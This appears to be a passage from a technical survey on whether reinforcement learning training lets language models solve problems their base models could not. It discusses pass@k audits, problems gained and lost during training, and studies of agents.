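The hardest problems are often missing from the training data because the teacher failed on them too. Yan and colleagues started with 94,000 problems and dropped those whose R1 traces were wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens, leaving 45,000. SPLICE excluded 370 of its 2,500 problems because the demonstrator ignored or contradicted even the strongest hints.

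When a trace exists, training on it carries a greater risk of memorisation than plain reinforcement learning, because the trace ends with the answer. A convincing test would therefore use new problems that need the same idea, and would also use a benchmark like AIME to check for damage to other skills.

An unsolved problem has no expert solution to train on. It can still have a verifier, such as Lean for a conjecture or a test suite for a program, so random exploration and tree search remain possible. The model can then benefit from expert text only through what it has learned from solutions to other problems.

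## Do trained models solve problems their base models could not?

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed each method. Other researchers have compared trained models with their base models problem by problem, counting the problems that training makes solvable and those the model can no longer solve. The dispute behind these comparisons began in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable without expanding the set of problems it can solve.

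Trained models beat their base models when each gets one attempt per problem, but the base models solve more problems when each gets hundreds. According to *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yue and colleagues found that only 0 to 1% of the problems in AIME 2024 and MATH-500 were solved by the trained model but not by its base model, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. They also found that the base models could already sample the kinds of solution that the trained models wrote. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, but training on a stronger model's solutions added new ways of reasoning.

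A base model can overtake its trained version when both get more attempts at each problem. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 2% of attempts. Training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 2%. The trained model can never score above 50% because it never solves the second problem, so the base model passes it at about 35 attempts and scores 99% with 256.

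These averages show only the net change in problems solved. If a model's score on 100 problems falls from 80 to 70, it may have stopped solving ten problems, or stopped solving thirty and started solving twenty others.

An early reply, *ProRL* (2025), reported that prolonged training does expand the set of problems a model can solve. According to Sun and colleagues, its evidence comes from tasks where the base model does badly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. A later version of the model was trained for a total of 3,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instruction following. Its trainer periodically reset the reference model used in the KL penalty, which lets the policy move further from its starting point.

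### Problems gained and lost in one training run

Chen and colleagues argue that a falling average can hide real gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through the MATH dataset. They then drew 256 answers per problem from the base model and from later checkpoints on three benchmarks outside the training set, and counted the changes. The base model solved 711 of the 976 problems at least once and never solved the other 265.

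The table also shows how many correct answers the trained model gave to each gained problem and how many the base model gave to each lost one.

| Correct answers out of 256 | Gained by epoch 2 | Gained by epoch 20 | Lost by epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 27 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 3 | 32 |

By the end, the model solved 114 fewer problems than before training, which lowered its pass@256 by 11.7 points.

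Some of these changes would happen even if the model stayed the same. Suppose a problem has c correct answers in two rounds of 256 samples. If its success rate did not change, each correct answer is equally likely to come from either round. The chance that all of them come from the second is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. This is 50% for one correct answer, 3.1% for five and 0.7% for seven.

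Chance cannot explain the losses. If training had changed nothing, a problem would be as likely to go from five or more correct answers to none as to go the other way, but at the final checkpoint 32 problems had dropped to none and only three had gone the other way.

The gains are harder to separate from noise. The trained model later lost 61 problems that the base model had answered correctly in exactly one sample, so there were at least 61 such problems. A second round of sampling from the base model would probably miss a quarter to a half of them, or roughly 15 to 30. By symmetry, it should solve a similar number of the problems that the first round missed. Resampling could therefore account for a good part of the 70 early gains.

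Five correct answers are stronger evidence for any one problem, but Chen and colleagues tested hundreds of problems. Among a hundred problems with the same 1.2% success rate before and after training, about one would go from no correct answers to five or more by chance.

They also report that 68 of the 265 problems had correct answers at two or more consecutive checkpoints. A single lucky sample can't explain this, but a low, constant success rate could. If each sample has a 0.003 chance of being correct, any two checkpoints will both produce a correct answer 29% of the time. Training probably made a few of the problems solvable, but it is hard to say how many without fresh samples from the base model.

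The sampling settings may exaggerate the losses. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution needs a token with a probability of 20%, and the only alternative has 80%. A temperature of 0.6 reduces the needed token's probability to 9%. If training lowers its original probability to 10%, the temperature reduces that to 2.5%, and the 95% rule then excludes the token. With less restrictive sampling, the trained model might solve some of the lost problems.

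Much of the drop in pass@256 came late in training. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on MinervaMath and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16% to 64%. Updates on these problems can hardly raise their pass@256, which is already close to 100%, but the updates still concentrate probability on the solutions the model favours. This fits the result that training only on all-wrong groups raised pass@256. All these figures come from a single training run.

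### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also fail a problem because it runs out of tokens. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang separates this from other failures in an audit of twenty released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. He compared each with the reasoning model it started from, using eight answers per problem. He writes the score for single attempts as

pass@1 = (share of answers that finish) × (share of finished answers that are correct)

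The *finishing* part of a gain is the change in the share of answers that are finished, multiplied by the trained model's accuracy on finished answers. The *reliability* part is the change in accuracy on finished answers, multiplied by the share of answers that the base model finishes.

Suppose the base model finishes half of its answers and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 65% of those right, for a score of 58.5%. Of the 28.5 points gained, 26 come from finishing more answers and 2.5 from getting more of the finished answers right.

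*Reach* measures the trained model's success on problems that the base model failed. Yang takes the problems on which the base model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, and adds up the trained model's success rates on them, so a problem solved once in eight tries counts an eighth as much as one always solved. Chance alone can make either model fail all eight times on a problem that the other solves, so he subtracts the base model's success rates on problems that the trained model finished and failed eight times. He then divides by the total number of problems and adjusts the other two parts so that all three add up to the whole gain.

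The table shows results for six of the models on the main set of 300 physics problems, each tested at the token limit it was trained with. QuestA and KnowRL were trained with hints but received none in this test.

| Trained model | Base answers that finish | Total gain (points) | Finishing | Reliability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 45% | 17.8 | 20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 94% | 8.4 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
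| QuestA, 1.5B | 98% | 2.1 | −3.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| KnowRL, 1.5B | 98% | 4.3 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| AceReason, 14B | 99% | 6.1 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 98% | 5.2 | −0.9 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

By this measure, ProRL v2's large gain comes entirely from finishing more of its answers. The model was trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and finishes 99% of its answers within that limit.

The base models can close much of such a gap with more tokens. Yang picked problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the base models at a limit of 8,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models scored 65% and the base models 38%, but the base models reached 59% with 64,000 tokens. On problems picked the same way at 4,000 tokens, the base models rose from 44% to 80% with more tokens, passing the 68% that the trained models scored at the 4,000-token limit.

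Of the twenty models, sixteen trained with limits that let the base model finish at least 93% of its answers, and all sixteen became more reliable. To find out why, Yang had a language model compare right answers by the trained models with wrong answers by the base models, on 40 problems that the base models solved in one to four of eight attempts. In 26 cases it identified a decisive step that the wrong answer had missed or mishandled. Each of those steps also appeared in the base model's other answers.

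Reach was at most 2.1 points on the main physics set, a harder physics set, MATH-500 and a set of 276 recent competition problems. AceReason-14B had the highest reach, on the competition problems, where its total gain was about 13.5 points.

### Do the new solutions hold up?

A base model can easily fail eight times in a row by chance, so Yang checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. He gave the base models 56 more attempts at each of 121 cases, and they solved 87. In another 22, the difference disappeared when he sampled both models again, and in nine the answers differed only in form. That left three real differences. He read the other 23 cases without resampling and found two more, for a total of 5 out of 144, or 3.5%.

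That figure comes from the main physics set, where Yang kept only problems that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the model in his own training experiment, solves at least sometimes. This filter limits how often the set can show a trained model solving problems its base model could not. Yang therefore added 671 physics problems without the filter, most of them harder.

On this set, the trained models solved 448 problems that their base models had failed, counting each pair of models separately. The base models solved 54% of these within 24 more attempts. After Yang resampled both sides, there were 162 problems that only the trained model in a pair had solved and 70 that only the base model had solved. The difference is about five problems per pair, or less than 1% of the set. Some pairs got only part of the extra sampling. Yang also did not read most of the remaining answers individually, so some of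 these successes may be due to differences in answer form.

QuestA and KnowRL had the largest reach on the harder set, at 1.8 and 1.5 points. In at least half their attempts, they solved ten and nine problems for which the base model had finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. On closer reading, 13 of these 19 successes held up. Two other models trained from the same base model without hints had one and three such successes. The difference suggests that training with hints can produce lasting gains, but the training data also differed among the four models. QuestA and KnowRL used the same problems, so their shared lead may come from those problems rather than the hints.

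Reach also excludes problems that the base model never solved but on which it ran out of tokens at least once. If Yang had counted these as unsolved, ProRL v2's reach on the main physics set would have risen to 6.7 points. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the base models of ProRL v2 and two other models with short token limits solved 44% of these cases. For thirteen models with longer limits, the figure was only 8%, so a lack of tokens explains few of their cases.

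Yang counts gains on these problems as changed behaviour rather than new knowledge. In 56 of 57 cases where one step decided the outcome, the base model had written that step in another answer. Checking for the step is a reasonable test of whether training taught the model a new fact, but it doesn't show that the base model could solve the problem. In the ten-step problem, every correct step would soon appear somewhere in the model's samples, but a complete solution appears only once in 169,000 attempts.

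One author did the audit, using a language model for most of the close reading. All the main comparisons start from reasoning models that had already learned from stronger models' solutions, which may leave less for reinforcement learning to add. Physics makes up at most about 1% of the reinforcement learning data for nearly every model whose data mix is reported. On MATH-500, the smaller base models were right 85 to 91% of the time when they finished within 16,000 tokens, so few unsolved problems remained.

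Four of the five models with at least seven billion parameters had more reach on the main physics set than any model below that size. But when Yang used a more lenient grader, the reach of the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 1.3 to 0.4 points. The original grader had rejected many correct answers from that model's base model because of their form, so it is unclear whether reach grows with size.

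### Agents that act over several turns

Two 2026 studies of agents, which use tools such as search or code execution over several turns, are more favourable to reinforcement learning. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer 200 questions with a search tool, over 1,000 steps. They then gave the base and trained models 64 attempts each at every test problem, with up to five rounds of search per attempt.

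| Test problems, 100 of each kind | Solved by base model | Solved after training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The training data contained no mathematics problems, so the results on those problems give a rough idea of the noise. Across the two kinds of search question, the trained model gained ten problems and lost two. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this favourable would occur about 2% of the time. This is some evidence of a real but small gain.

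Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain specifically to questions that need dependent searches, but the counts are the same for questions that need independent ones. Their comparison with imitation supports a narrower claim, that imitation hurt performance only on the harder, dependent-search questions. A model trained to imitate expert search records for the same 200 questions gained three of the dependent-search problems and lost seven, but improved slightly on those with independent searches.

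Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts rose. They tested agents on programming, tool use, database queries and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. With eight attempts and tight turn limits, the trained agents' advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. They report curves of average success, which again don't separate the problems agents learned to solve from those they could no longer solve after training.

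Training did not improve individual decisions overall. Zhu and colleagues placed the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B in identical situations and scored their next actions. The trained model did better than the base model in 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake ones. Those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7% when the researchers inserted a mistake just before the scored action. The trained model went on to solve the programming task after these mistakes 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

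An agent that recovers from mistakes can complete more long tasks without making better individual moves. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent gets each right 70% of the time. If one mistake ends the attempt, it completes the task 2.8% of the time. If it can repair half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 85% per step and about 20% for the whole task. Recovery could therefore make some tasks solvable within a realistic number of attempts, even though the base model could already produce every action they need.

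### Why invented tasks give clearer results

A model that had failed every Manufactoria test puzzle in 128 attempts solved almost all of them after training. Several differences between this experiment and the audits help explain why the audits found so much less improvement of this kind.

The test puzzles share one kind of solution, so a model that learns a single procedure can go from solving none of the 100 problems to solving nearly all. On a mathematics or physics benchmark, a new idea may help with only one or two test problems, and a gain that small is hard to distinguish from chance in an audit.

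Because the language was invented, the base model also had little relevant pretraining. In contrast, base models are pretrained on a lot of mathematics and physics, so they may already solve many benchmark problems occasionally. If so, reinforcement learning mostly makes them more reliable.

Another difference is that the audits use new problems, while many of the remedies aim to solve the hard problems in the training set. In Yang's experiment, repeated training raised success on the hard problems where the model had earned a reward, but not on other hard problems. An audit that used only new problems would not have measured that improvement.

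The training methods also differ. Plain GRPO also failed on Manufactoria until partial credit produced the first complete solutions. The twenty models in Yang's audit were trained with rewards for final answers, sometimes adjusted for length, and only QuestA and KnowRL were given hints. The audit therefore mostly shows what ordinary training achieves and provides little evidence about methods designed to produce a first success.
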